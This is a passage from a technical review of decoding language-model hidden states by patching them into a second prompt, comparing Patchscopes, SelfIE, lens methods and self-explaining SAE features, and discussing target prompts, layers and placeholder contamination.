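# Choosing prompts, layers and scale when decoding a language model's hidden states by patching

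## How a hidden state is decoded by patching it into a second prompt

Decoding by patching is an interpretability technique for finding out what the vectors inside a language model mean. A researcher runs the model on one text and copies a hidden state, which is a vector from the middle of the computation. The researcher then runs the model on a second text, worded so that the model will name or describe whatever is at a certain position, and writes the vector into that position. The model generates text, which the researcher reads as a description of the vector. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) presented the technique in *Patchscopes*, and Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) presented nearly the same one at about the same time in *SelfIE*, short for "self-interpretation of embeddings".

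Older tools gave narrower answers. A probe, for instance, is a small classifier trained to detect one property in a vector, which requires labelled examples and a list of possible answers chosen in advance. Patching in its basic form needs no training, and the answer can be a whole sentence. That sentence depends not only on the vector but also on the wording of the second prompt, the slot, the layers the vector comes from and goes to, and the vector's length. Poor settings can produce fluent text unrelated to what the vector encodes.

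### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write a sentence, the software picks a token based on these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

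The model first swaps each token for a vector, its embedding, which in the largest GPT-2 is a list of 1,600 numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers (48 in that model). A layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, computes an update and adds it to the vector that came in. Chen and colleagues write layer ℓ as two such additions:

ĥ(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(h(ℓ−1))

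h(ℓ) = ĥ(ℓ) + MLP(ĥ(ℓ))

The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that processes one token position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions. In the models discussed here, attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so the vector at the fourth token can depend only on tokens one to four.

Each layer of the model adds to the same running vector, called the residual stream. The hidden state h(i, ℓ) is the value of the residual stream at position i after layer ℓ, so a 20-token prompt in a 48-layer model produces 960 hidden states. After the final layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix called the unembedding, W_U, to get one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

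A hidden state starts out as little more than the identity of a token and picks up context as it passes through the layers. The embedding of "Kingdom" is the same in every text, but a few layers higher, the vector at that position may also encode the "United" before it. Nobody can see this by looking at the numbers in the vector.

### One decoding run

In the example with which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduce the method, the source prompt is "Amazon's former CEO attended Oscars", and the question is what the model has in its hidden state at the word "CEO". The run goes like this:

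1. The researcher runs the model on the source prompt.
2. From that run she copies the hidden state at "CEO" after some chosen layer, the source layer. She may transform the vector at this point. In the example she leaves it alone.
3. She starts a second run, on the target prompt "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?", and lets it proceed up to a chosen target layer. There she overwrites the hidden state at the question mark, the placeholder token, with the vector from "CEO".
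4. The model carries on from that layer as usual and generates text.

The text is "Jeff Bezos".

Each item in the target prompt is a word, an arrow and the same word again. A model trained to predict the next word will tend to continue this pattern, as Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024) explain in a blog post also titled *Patchscopes*. If "dog" replaced the question mark, the model should output "dog". The patch puts a vector there instead of a word, and the model repeats whatever the vector represents. If the vector still represented only the word "CEO", the model should output "CEO". The output "Jeff Bezos" suggests that the position had already drawn on "Amazon's former" when the vector was copied. It cannot have drawn on "attended Oscars", because attention does not reach later words. In the blog post's second example, "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret…", the hidden state at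 the pronoun "It" after layer 4 decodes to "Patchscopes". Both examples were hand-picked to illustrate the mechanism.

The patch does not replace the hidden states of the target prompt's other tokens at any layer, or those of the placeholder below the target layer, where the model has already processed it as a question mark. Later positions can still attend to these states.

### The notation of the two papers

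Ghandeharioun and colleagues specify the source by four items, (S, i, M, ℓ): the source prompt S, the position i, the model M and the source layer ℓ. The target takes five, (T, i*, f, M*, ℓ*): the target prompt T, the position i* of the placeholder, a mapping function f, the model M* that does the decoding, and the target layer ℓ*. The patch is then a single assignment, where the bar marks hidden states of the second run:

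h̄(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(i, ℓ))

In the "CEO" example, M* is the same model as M, i* is the last position of the target prompt, and f is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Decoding with a different model requires a less trivial f, which converts the d numbers in a hidden state of M into the d* numbers in a hidden state of M*. f can also be a learned transformation between layers of one model.

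*SelfIE*, by Chen and colleagues, describes the same operation with different letters. The star is easy to misread because it marks the source in *SelfIE* but the target in *Patchscopes*.

| | *Patchscopes* | *SelfIE* |
|---|---|---|
| Source position and source layer | i, ℓ | i*, ℓ* |
| Target prompt | T | I ("interpretation prompt") |
| Target position and target layer | i*, ℓ* | s, k |
| Mapping function | f | none; the vector goes in unchanged |
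| Decoding model | M*, which may differ from M | always the source model |

A *SelfIE* setting of k = 3 is therefore ℓ* = 3 in the notation of *Patchscopes*. Layer numbers can also differ by one between texts. Chen and colleagues number the embedding 0 and the first layer's output 1. Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) number the first layer's output 0 in Google's interactive explainer *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* Anyone copying a layer setting from one codebase to another should check which convention each follows.

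### The logit lens as a special case

The logit lens, introduced in 2020, is a simpler predecessor of patching. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the model and applies the unembedding to it directly, skipping the remaining layers. This produces logits, the scores that go into the softmax, which rank the vocabulary tokens and give a kind of early guess at the next word.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what this leaves out. The model's real output comes from h(ℓ) plus the updates of all the layers still to come. The logit lens sets those updates to zero:

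LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W_U

The model already applies LayerNorm, a normalisation step, before the unembedding. The shortcut works tolerably on GPT-2 and badly on several other models, partly because later layers may represent the same feature differently from earlier ones. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues partly corrects this by learning a matrix A and a vector b for each layer and replacing h with Ah + b. Training chooses A and b so that the prediction decoded from Ah + b matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

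In the terms of *Patchscopes*, both lenses are patches with the target layer set to the last layer, ℓ* = L*. For the logit lens f is the identity, and for the tuned lens f is the map Ah + b. In both cases, the target prompt has no effect on the prediction at the patched position. The patch overwrites whatever that position had gathered from the prompt, and there is no attention after the last layer to bring in information from the other tokens. The next-token prediction therefore depends only on the patched vector and the unembedding.

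Such a patch can also decode the vector into only one token. When the model generates a second token, its attention layers read the inputs to each layer at earlier positions, and a vector patched in as the final output is not among them. Generating a whole sentence about the vector therefore requires an earlier target layer ℓ*. The layers above ℓ* then process the vector together with the target prompt, which lets the prompt influence the output. In a 40-layer model, a vector patched in after layer 10 goes through 30 more layers before it becomes words.

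When the source and target layers differ, the layers just above ℓ* receive a vector produced by a quite different layer, so it is not obvious that patching should work. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that it works because every layer adds to the same residual stream, which leads the layers to share a representation and lets a vector from one depth be interpreted at another. Measurements by Belrose and colleagues suggest that this sharing is limited. They found that the statistics of hidden states differ more between layers that are farther apart, though the corrections they learned for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with a modest loss of performance.

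### Decodable is not the same as stored

Suppose a patch gives the right answer. It is tempting to conclude that the answer was in the vector, and that does not follow.

In the "Jeff Bezos" example, the hidden state at "CEO" may already have encoded the name, or it may have encoded something like "former head of Amazon", and the upper layers of the second run supplied the name from what the model had learned in training. The output would be the same in both cases. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that the computation after the patch can add information, so a successful decoding does not guarantee that the vector stored everything in the output. It does show that the model can get from the vector to the answer without further help from the source prompt, which the second run does not contain. In their words, the information "can be decoded from the patched representation via the post-patching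 computation".

How strong the evidence from a patch is depends on the claim it is meant to support. Hussein and colleagues describe patching the hidden state of "Spain" into a prompt about the largest city of a country and checking whether "Madrid" appears. "Madrid" is good evidence that the model has identified the country, wherever the city's name came from. It is much weaker evidence that the vector at some early layer already contains the name of the largest city, since the model could work that out from the country alone.

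Longer outputs are also harder to interpret because they may include information that was not in the vector. Chen and colleagues give the example of a vector that decodes to "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The vector may have encoded only the mountain, and the language model may have added the rest to complete the sentence after generating "Mount Everest".

A failure to decode an attribute is also ambiguous. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues could not decode the attribute they wanted from a late layer's hidden state, they suggested that the information might still be present in a form that the rest of the model cannot easily use.

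### Default settings

*Patchscopes* uses three main target prompts. The identity prompt is the list of repeated tokens. A relation prompt states a fact without its subject, and a description prompt lists a few names with short descriptions, followed by an x with no description. *SelfIE* uses a request for a summary. In all four cases, the vector is patched in at its original length, although hidden states differ in length from layer to layer.

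For the identity prompt, the appendix of *Patchscopes* sets the target layer equal to the source layer (ℓ* = ℓ). The main text describes all the methods under comparison as patching into the final layer, but that cannot be meant literally, since the prompt would then have no effect. The relation prompt has no default target layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried every combination of source and target layer, and counted an example as correct for a given source layer if any target layer produced the answer within 20 tokens. Anyone who must choose one target layer beforehand should expect a lower score. For the description prompt, *Patchscopes* again uses ℓ* = ℓ, whereas Hussein and colleagues use the same prompt but always patch into the first layer.

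Chen and colleagues repeat their placeholder five times and write the same vector into all five positions. They do this again at every forward pass, once for each new token. Their prompt is in chat format. The placeholders fill the user's turn, and Chen and colleagues supply the opening words of the model's reply in advance.

| | Identity (*Patchscopes*) | Relation (*Patchscopes*) | Description (*Patchscopes*) | *SelfIE* |
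|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target prompt | Random tokens, each repeated after an arrow, as in "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?" | A relation in words, as in "The largest city in x" | Three names with descriptions, as in "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", then "x" | Placeholders as the user's message; the reply begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:" |
| Placeholder | The last token, once | "x", last position, once | "x", last position, once | "X", five times |
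| Source layer ℓ | Every layer | Every layer | The first 10 layers | Varies with the experiment |
| Target layer ℓ* | Same as the source layer | Every layer; any success counts | Same as the source layer | 3 |
| Scaling | None | None | None | None |
| Main models | LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B, Pythia 12B | GPT-J 6B | Vicuna 7B and 13B, Pythia 6.9B and 12B | LLaMA-2-70B-Chat |

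## The target prompt: repeating, describing, completing or explaining

Suppose a hidden state represents Spain. With an identity prompt, the model should output "Spain". With "The largest city in x", it should output "Madrid", and with a description prompt, something like "country in Europe". All three answers are correct, but each one shows only part of what the vector encodes.

Choosing a target prompt therefore mostly means choosing a question. The wording also matters because the model can make up much more when it has to explain something than when it only has to repeat one token. Researchers have used about half a dozen kinds of prompt but have rarely tried two of them on the same vectors.

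### The identity prompt

The identity prompt requires the least of the model, which only has to copy. The repeated tokens are random, so they share only the repetition and don't indicate what kind of thing the vector might represent.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this prompt to test how early a model settles on its next token, a narrower question than the one behind the "Jeff Bezos" example. They took vectors from the last position of a text, where the model predicts what comes next, and counted a decoding as correct if it gave the token that the model went on to predict. For the text "The capital of France is", the correct answer would be "Paris", even though the vector comes from the word "is".

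Ghandeharioun and colleagues took 12,000 random samples from the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, and trimmed them to random lengths so that the patched position varied. They used four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. For each layer, they estimated the model's final prediction with the logit lens, with a tuned lens, and by patching into an identity prompt at the same layer (ℓ* = ℓ). Only the tuned lens needs training, so they trained it on 10,000 of the samples and kept the other 2,000 as the test set.

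Their tuned lens is not quite the original one, which Belrose and colleagues trained to match the model's final prediction. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted the map Ah + b by linear regression, which brings the mapped vector as close as possible to the final hidden state:

minimise Σ ‖A h(ℓ) + b − h(L)‖²

A mapped vector can be close to the final one and still give the wrong token the highest score. A method that beats this version therefore won't necessarily beat the original.

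The experiment has two measures. Precision@1 is the share of test examples in which the most probable token of the estimate is also the most probable token of the model's real output. Surprisal takes the estimate's top token, t, and looks up how probable the model itself considered it:

surprisal = −log p(L)(t)

Lower surprisal is better. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.7 for a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5, and about 6.9 for one at 0.001. Unlike Precision@1, surprisal distinguishes a near miss from an absurd guess.

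From layer 10 upwards, the identity prompt did better than both the logit lens and the tuned lens in all four models. Below layer 10, all the methods did badly. The identity prompt did about as well as the logit lens there, and the tuned lens did slightly better, possibly because of its training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues expected low scores in these layers because the model is still gathering context.

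They also report "a gain of up to 98%" over the other methods in layers 18 to 22, but they do not specify which lens, which model or which of the two measures. This does not mean that the identity prompt was right 98% of the time. It is most likely a relative gain in precision@1 over one of the lenses at the most favourable point. If that lens was right on 30% of the texts, for example, the identity prompt would have been right on a little over 59%. A gain of 98 percentage points would require the patch to succeed almost every time at a layer where the lens almost always failed. The figure could also be a 98% reduction in surprisal. The consistent advantage from about layer 10 is a safer result to cite.

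Some of that advantage may come from the upper layers, which the lenses skip, and not from the prompt. In a control that helps separate the two, Ghandeharioun and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with padding tokens and patched the vector into a single ordinary token at the end. Position affects the model's computation, so the padding kept the vector at the same position as in the source text. This single-token prompt used the upper layers but gave the model nothing to imitate. It did worse overall than the identity prompts, so the demonstrations do seem to contribute something.

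The same test, on LLaMA2 13B only, compared five random sets of demonstrations of different lengths. The results were stable, mainly in the upper layers. The architecture guarantees some of this stability. With ℓ* = ℓ, a vector from layer 35 of a 40-layer model passes through only five more attention layers, so the demonstrations have little chance to influence it, and at the last layer they have none. The five sets agreed less in the lower layers, where agreement would be better evidence of robustness.

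All five were also lists of repeated tokens. The test varied the demonstrations but not the kind of prompt, so we can't tell from it whether an instruction or a question would have worked better or worse. Ghandeharioun and colleagues leave comparing few-shot prompts with instructions to future work.

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) provides a little evidence from outside the paper that a result can carry over to another kind of target prompt. It studies the layers at which a concept becomes decodable during translation, using source prompts that translate from German into Italian. The main experiment patches the vector into a French-to-Chinese translation prompt about a different concept. A second experiment patches it into an identity prompt without arrows, where each word appears twice. The second experiment supported the findings of the first, but it used only 38 prompts and was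 meant to check the finding about layers, so it does not show which prompt decodes better.

### Completing a fact or describing a subject

With a relation prompt such as "The largest city in x", the vector only has to supply the subject, which makes the answer easy to mark. The prompt is also easy to test beforehand by replacing x with the subject's name as ordinary text. Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only the facts that the model could complete in this test. Without it, a failed decoding might only mean that the model lacks the fact or that the prompt's wording doesn't elicit it.

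The disadvantage of a relation prompt is that the researcher has to know what to ask. It can show whether the model can produce a country's largest city from a vector, but not that the vector represents a river.

The description prompt leaves the choice of topic to the model. Its three examples (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung) set a format of a name followed by a short phrase like those that open Wikipedia articles. This format suits vectors that represent people, places or companies, but the model may well produce a tidy description even for a vector that mostly encodes a grammatical pattern, which the format doesn't fit.

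Few-shot prompts also tend to make the model continue the list with another item after it describes the patched one. In the few-shot version of their attribute experiments, Ghandeharioun and colleagues looked for the demonstration template in the output and discarded everything after it. Without this step, a correct answer could appear in an invented example unrelated to the vector.

### Asking for a summary or a repetition

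Chen and colleagues started from a chat model's ability to summarise or repeat a passage on request. Besides the default *SelfIE* prompt, which asks for a summary, they give one that asks for repetition: "[X] Please repeat the previous message", where [X] is the placeholder.

Asking for a summary leaves the content and length of the answer up to the model, which makes this prompt useful for exploring but hard to score. To get a score, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt. They generated 12,900 short scenarios with TextWorld, a platform for text-based games. Each scenario ends with an object in one of two opposite states, such as open or closed. They took the hidden state at the last mention of the object and had the model choose only between the object's two possible states.

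On 3,400 test scenarios, this was right about 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the source layer. That is close to a linear probe trained on 100 samples, and the patching involved no training. But the test was fairly lenient. Picking one of the two states at random would be right half the time, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the right state, even if it also contained the wrong one. More importantly, the prompt already contains both candidate answers. A vector can hold enough information to make the model choose "open" from the two but not enough to make it produce the word in a free summary. The 60% to 80% accuracy therefore applies to the two-way choice and shouldn't be expected from the default prompt.

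### Asking what the vector means

Kharlapenko and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, applied patching to a different kind of vector. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that splits hidden states into many parts, of which only a few are active at a time. Each part has a direction in activation space, which researchers call a feature. There is no source prompt here, because the vector does not come from any particular text. Kharlapenko and colleagues multiply the direction by a chosen scale and write it into a prompt that treats it as a word:

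*What is the meaning of the word "X"?*

The target prompt also includes the start of the reply, *The meaning of the word "X" is "*, which the model then completes. The vector replaces X in both the question and the reply. This often gives a sensible definition, but the result depends heavily on the scale. When the scale is too high, one typical output is "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". That reads like a definition of "word", which appears in the prompt.

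The meaning prompt can miss what a feature represents when the feature concerns spelling, because the prompt asks about meaning. Kharlapenko and colleagues found an example in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, where one feature is active only on words that start with "Char". The meaning prompt produced definitions related to gifts, as in "charity", or to being pleasant and charming. These make sense if you already know the answer, but Kharlapenko and colleagues admit that it is practically impossible to work backwards from them to "Char".

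They therefore tried a second prompt:

*Repeat "X" four times exactly as it is written.*

The reply begins with a numbered list in which X already fills the first three places, and the model completes the fourth. This recovered the token "to some extent". The same vector therefore produces words related to charity and charm under the definition prompt and something closer to the token's letters under the repetition prompt. Neither output is wrong, but the repeated token better describes when the feature is active, while the definitions show more of what the model can associate with it.

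A similar gap appears with a feature that is most active on the word "compile" and weakly active on some synonyms. Kharlapenko and colleagues used this feature to compare the meaning prompt with auto-interp, a method in which a separate language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label. Auto-interp identified the word "compile", while the meaning prompt gave the word's broader sense but not the word itself.

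Whether that counts as a correct answer strongly affects how good the method looks. Kharlapenko and colleagues took 100 features where another language model judged that patching and auto-interp disagreed, and graded them by hand under two standards. Under the more forgiving standard, only the patched explanation was correct for 33 features, and only the auto-interp label was correct for 9. Under the stricter standard, the counts were 20 and 21.

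These counts are rough. The two standards were supposed to differ only in how generously the markers read the patched explanations, but the number of auto-interp labels they accepted also rose, from 44 to 60, so the markers' judgement must have shifted between the two rounds. Auto-interp was also at a disadvantage because its labels came from GPT-3.5 and a small number of example texts.

The repeat prompt's failures are also easier to spot. When it fails, the output is usually a blank or the word "repeat", probably copied from the instruction, whereas a failed meaning prompt tends to produce a fluent definition of something else. But the two prompts often fail on the same feature, so trying a second prompt will not always help. Kharlapenko and colleagues describe a feature, apparently connected with "Sara" and "trace", that neither prompt interpreted correctly.

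Later work has adopted the meaning prompt with few changes. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses it for an untrained baseline, with the question about meaning for base models and "Briefly define the word" for instruction-following models. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) uses a single template for all its experiments and drops "the word", so the question is what the vector means. This change seems sensible for features that do not correspond to a word.

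### Learning the prompt instead of writing it

People wrote all of these prompts by guessing what a language model would respond to. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared hand-written prompts with learned ones to measure how much such a guess can miss.

Pal and colleagues wanted to know whether a hidden state contains information about tokens further ahead than the next one. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J 6B continues with "New York City". They copied the hidden state at "in" and used it to replace the hidden state of the last token in an unrelated prompt, at the same layer. They tried four hand-written prompts. Two were "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" and "The multi-tokens present here are", each followed by an opening quotation mark. The other two introduced a list or description of the concepts in a hidden state.

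The learned alternative is a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors that replaces word embeddings and need not correspond to any words. Pal and colleagues trained a separate soft prompt of ten vectors for each of GPT-J's 28 layers. They kept the model frozen and used gradient descent to adjust the vectors until the probabilities predicted in the patched run were as close as possible to those in the original run, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They trained on 10,000 tokens and tested on another 1,000, all from places where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token.

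The main score is for the second token ahead, "York" in the example. The patched run receives the first token, "New", as ordinary text, and "New" alone makes "York" a reasonable guess. A bigram model, which uses only counts of neighbouring tokens, was right 20.1% of the time.

Pal and colleagues report results at layer 14, where the learned prompt did best, for different kinds of token at the end of the source text:

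| Last token of the source text | Hand-written prompt | Learned prompt | Linear map to a later hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 characters | 21.8% | 46.9% | 24.9% |
| 4 or more characters | 18.0% | 52.1% | 24.4% |
| Lowercase, after a space | 19.2% | 51.9% | 20.8% |
| Uppercase, no space before it | 0.0% | 23.3% | 26.3% |

The first two rows together cover the whole test set. Their weighted average is about 20% for the hand-written prompts and 49% for the learned one, so at this layer the hand-written prompts did no better than the bigram counts. A researcher who had used only the hand-written prompts would have concluded that the vector holds almost no information about the second token ahead, which the learned prompt shows is wrong. The learned prompt does not lead in the last row, but that row covers only 2.4% of the test set, about 24 examples.

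The learned prompt's accuracy also rose with the model's confidence, from 26% in the lowest confidence band to 95% in the highest, so a researcher could use confidence to decide which decodings to trust.

The gap between 20% and 49% doesn't show how much worse hand-written prompts usually do than learned ones. GPT-J is a base model with no training in following instructions, so sentences about "this hidden state" are unlikely to guide its output much. Pal and colleagues did not test anything like the identity prompt with its repeated examples. The comparison also covers only one model, at the layer where the learned prompt works best.

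Learning a soft prompt has its own drawbacks. It requires training data and a target. Here the target was the model's own continuation, which is available for any text, but the question "what does this vector mean?" has no such ready-made target. The learned vectors also can't be read as a question, so it is harder to tell what question the output answers.

### How much the exact wording matters

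Controlled tests of wording are few, even in 2025 and 2026. Most papers pick one prompt of a suitable kind and keep it.

The comments under the post by Kharlapenko and colleagues include some informal trials. A reader replaced "word" in the meaning prompt with "concept" and with "number", and got slightly different explanations at higher scales. Adding "Explain", "refers to" or "means" to a very short prompt either made the output worse or made no clear difference.

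The same reader got by far the best results by collecting five to ten of the texts that activate a feature most strongly, replacing the activating word with the placeholder, and putting all of them into the target prompt. With this prompt, the model produced "compile" every time across a wide range of scales, and "Char" too. However, the texts themselves may reveal the answer. A model that sees several sentences with the same word missing can often fill the gap without a patched vector, and the reader did not report a run without one. The result is useful for finding a good label for a feature, but it is weak evidence of what can be decoded from the vector.

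Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic test in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They took relation prompts for six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write four paraphrases of each. They then decoded vectors from layer 15 with the original prompts and with the paraphrases, using both untrained patching and a decoder fine-tuned on questions about hidden states.

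Accuracy fell by 0.014 on average with untrained patching and by 0.044 with the fine-tuned decoder. But untrained patching was much less accurate elsewhere in the paper, where its scores at layer 15 on the same six tasks range from 0.06 to 0.16 and average just under 0.1, while the fine-tuned decoder averages about 0.6. If the original prompts scored about the same in the wording test, untrained patching was more sensitive to wording in relative terms, losing roughly a seventh of its accuracy while the fine-tuned decoder lost about a fourteenth.

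Average accuracy also conceals how much the text changes. Li and colleagues print the outputs for one vector, from a source text about the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin:

| Target prompt | What untrained patching produced |
|---|---|
| The official currency of x | The dirham of the United Arab Emirates |
| The monetary unit of x | The peso, and then the US dollar |
| The legal tender of x | A quiz question about which country has the most attractive design |
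| The national currency of x | The peso, with a mention of the central bank of the Philippines |
| What is the official currency? x | The Dominican peso |

All five answers are wrong, so accuracy is unchanged, but someone trying to find out what an unknown vector stands for would draw five quite different conclusions from them. This is a single example, at a source layer where the method rarely works, but it suggests a simple test. If a few paraphrases of a prompt change the answer from somewhere in the Gulf to somewhere in the Caribbean, the vector is probably not determining it.

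Agreement among the outputs is less informative than disagreement, because the paraphrases all push the model towards currencies and some currencies are likelier guesses than others. Three of the five outputs mention a peso, so a researcher who took a majority vote would have been fairly confident in the wrong currency.

Li and colleagues also wrote prompts with a false hint, such as a remark that the currency is probably the forint, followed by "but I'm not sure". These prompts lowered accuracy further, especially for the fine-tuned decoder. With the New Zealand coin, untrained patching continued the hedge rather than repeating the false currency, producing a sentence about also not being sure whether Saudi Arabia had any other currencies.

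## The placeholder token: which token, where, and how many copies

Every target prompt needs a placeholder token, often the letter "x", whose hidden state the vector replaces. The choice of token matters because the patch takes effect only at the target layer. In the layers below, the model processes an ordinary "x", so the text it generates may describe that letter instead of the vector. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination.

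### How contamination happens

Take a model with 40 layers and a patch after layer 10, so ℓ* = 10, and count the embedding as layer 0. The placeholder's position then holds three kinds of hidden state:

- After layers 0 to 9, the states of the original "x".
- After layer 10, the patched vector.
- After layers 11 to 40, whatever the model computes from the patched vector.

In each layer, a token after the placeholder reads the states that earlier positions had after the layer below. It therefore reads the original "x" in layers 1 to 10 and the patched vector only from layer 11. In a model with L layers, later tokens read the original placeholder in ℓ* layers and the patched vector, or its processed form, in the other L − ℓ*. This also holds for generated tokens, because the model runs each of them through all 40 layers before it predicts the next one.

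By layer 10, the hidden state of a later token may already encode that an "x" came before it. The upper 30 layers then have to combine this with information from the patched vector. The first 10 layers are only a quarter of the model's 40, but the early layers also resolve what most names refer to.

The one exception is when the placeholder is the last token of the prompt. The model then predicts the first new token from the placeholder's own final hidden state, which it computes from the patched vector and the preceding tokens. Those tokens cannot attend to the "x" after them, so a one-token answer to an identity prompt is free of contamination at any target layer.

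In a longer answer, only the first token has this protection. With the description prompt, that token is usually just the colon after the name, because the model tends to copy the format of the examples. The model then predicts the description from tokens that have attended to the original "x".

If the placeholder is in the middle of the prompt, it can still affect even the first generated token. In "The capital of x is", the model predicts the answer from the position of "is", which has attended to the "x" in the lower layers.

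### What the published examples show

Ghandeharioun and colleagues noticed the problem in their experiment with descriptions of famous names, where the source and target layers are the same. They patched the last token of "Paris Hilton" in Vicuna 13B, a 40-layer chat model. The vector from layer 1 decoded to a type of pasta, presumably because "ton" suggested "rigatoni". Layers 2 to 4 gave the Hilton hotels, and layers 5 and 6 gave the right person. From layer 7 onwards, the model described the placeholder. Two other names went wrong as well:

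| Layer | "Paris Hilton" | "Dwayne Johnson" | "James Bond" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Socialite and television personality | Former professional wrestler and actor | Code name for fictional British secret agent James Bond |
| 7 | Placeholder for a variable or concept | Abbreviation for the United States | Code name for a fictional British secret agent |
| 9 | Variable representing any number of things or concepts | Variable representing any number of other options | Subject of the 007 novels and films |
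| 10 | x is a placeholder | Variable representing any number of other options or possibilities | Variable representing the number of the film in the James Bond series |

The last output for "James Bond" is the most informative because it combines a description of "x" with the content of the vector, as you would expect if both influenced later tokens. Complete failures such as "x is a placeholder" would also occur if the vector had stopped having any effect.

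Contamination did not affect every name. "Queen Victoria" decoded correctly up to and including layer 10, where the published examples end. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also print six examples from Pythia 12B, and none shows contamination. But the only name that appears for both models is "Will Smith", and neither model's examples for it go beyond layer 3. Pythia may be less susceptible, or its names may have been easier to decode.

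Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that these observations are qualitative, and they assigned the labels by hand. One label is debatable, because they count "Abbreviation for the United States" as contamination although it does not obviously describe an "x". They also suggest that contamination may be one reason why the descriptions, on average, become less similar to Wikipedia's after about layer 5. They leave it to future work to measure the effect, try other placeholders and explain the difference between models.

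The comparison is also confounded because the source and target layers rise together, so going from layer 6 to layer 7 changes both the vector and where it is written. The word "placeholder" in the output makes it fairly clear where the text came from, but doesn't explain why the switch happened at layer 7. To separate the two causes, a researcher could write the vector from layer 6, which decodes correctly, into layers 7 to 10. If the model described "x" again, the target layer would be the cause.

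A simpler check is to run the target prompt once without a patch. This shows what the model generates for a bare "x", so the same text is easy to recognise in a patched run.

### Patching at the embedding layer

The number of contaminated layers equals ℓ*, so patching at the embedding (ℓ* = 0) removes the problem altogether. The model then never processes the original token. Several common set-ups already come close to this:

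| | Placeholder | Copies | Layers in which later tokens read the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description prompt, Ghandeharioun and colleagues | "x" | 1 | 1 to 10, depending on the source layer |
| Summary prompt, Chen and colleagues | "X" | 5 | 3 |
| Meaning prompt, *Self-explaining SAE features* | "X" | 2 | About 2 |
| Meaning prompt, *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* | A reserved special token | 2 | 0 |

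The third row uses layer 2 by default, but Kharlapenko and colleagues report that patching at layer 0 or at the input embedding works as well. They don't give figures for the comparison.

Some evidence on the other side comes from models trained to read patched vectors. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) studies language models fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. It usually adds the vector to the placeholder's hidden state after the second layer, with norm matching. When it instead replaced the token embedding and used a fixed scale, every run on Qwen3-8B did significantly worse. The paper suggests this may be because the residual stream before the first layer has very little cosine similarity to the residual stream later on, so a vector from the middle of the model would be in the wrong "basis" for the embedding layer.

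This result is weaker than it sounds, because the paper states that it has no formal ablation and the two methods differ in three ways: the layer, adding versus replacing, and how the scale is set. The result also does not show that contamination is harmless. Adding a vector leaves the placeholder's own state in the sum, which a fine-tuned model can learn to ignore because it sees the same placeholder in every training example, but a frozen model cannot.

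In untrained decoding, patching at the embedding always removes contamination, but it may not give better descriptions. A vector from layer 20 may suit some target layers better than others for reasons unrelated to the placeholder.

### Neutral placeholders

If the target layer has to be higher, the obvious remedy is to use a placeholder with as little meaning as possible. The token "x" is a poor choice by this standard because it is a letter of the alphabet and is widely used as a variable.

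The reader of *Self-explaining SAE features* who tried different wordings found that the explanations drifted towards letters and characters at higher scales, and attributed this to the "X" in the prompt. If so, enough of the original token survives even a patch at about layer 2 to affect the answer. The reader replaced "X" with Gemma's special token for unknown words and shortened the prompt to little more than the placeholder and a question mark.

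With the new placeholder and a shorter prompt, the explanations became more consistent. For the "Char" feature, the reader estimated that the model now produced the exact token about 80% of the time, and credited most of the improvement to the placeholder. The outputs printed for each setting are too few to support a percentage. The reader judged by eye that four features improved. Gemma's other special tokens, such as those for padding and the start of a turn, did not seem any better than the one for unknown words.

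*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* uses a similar token for Llama models, a reserved token with no assigned meaning, to keep the placeholder's meaning out of the descriptions. According to the paper, this precaution was unnecessary because the patching is always at layer 0, and it would matter only at a later layer.

Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison in *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, though their aim was to replace a whole instruction with one vector, not to decode hidden states. They combined the hidden states of an instruction such as "Given a country, return its capital" from layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in a weighted sum, with weights from a small trained network. They then wrote the result over a placeholder at layer 2 of a second run that otherwise contained only "Italy:", to which the model should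 answer "Rome".

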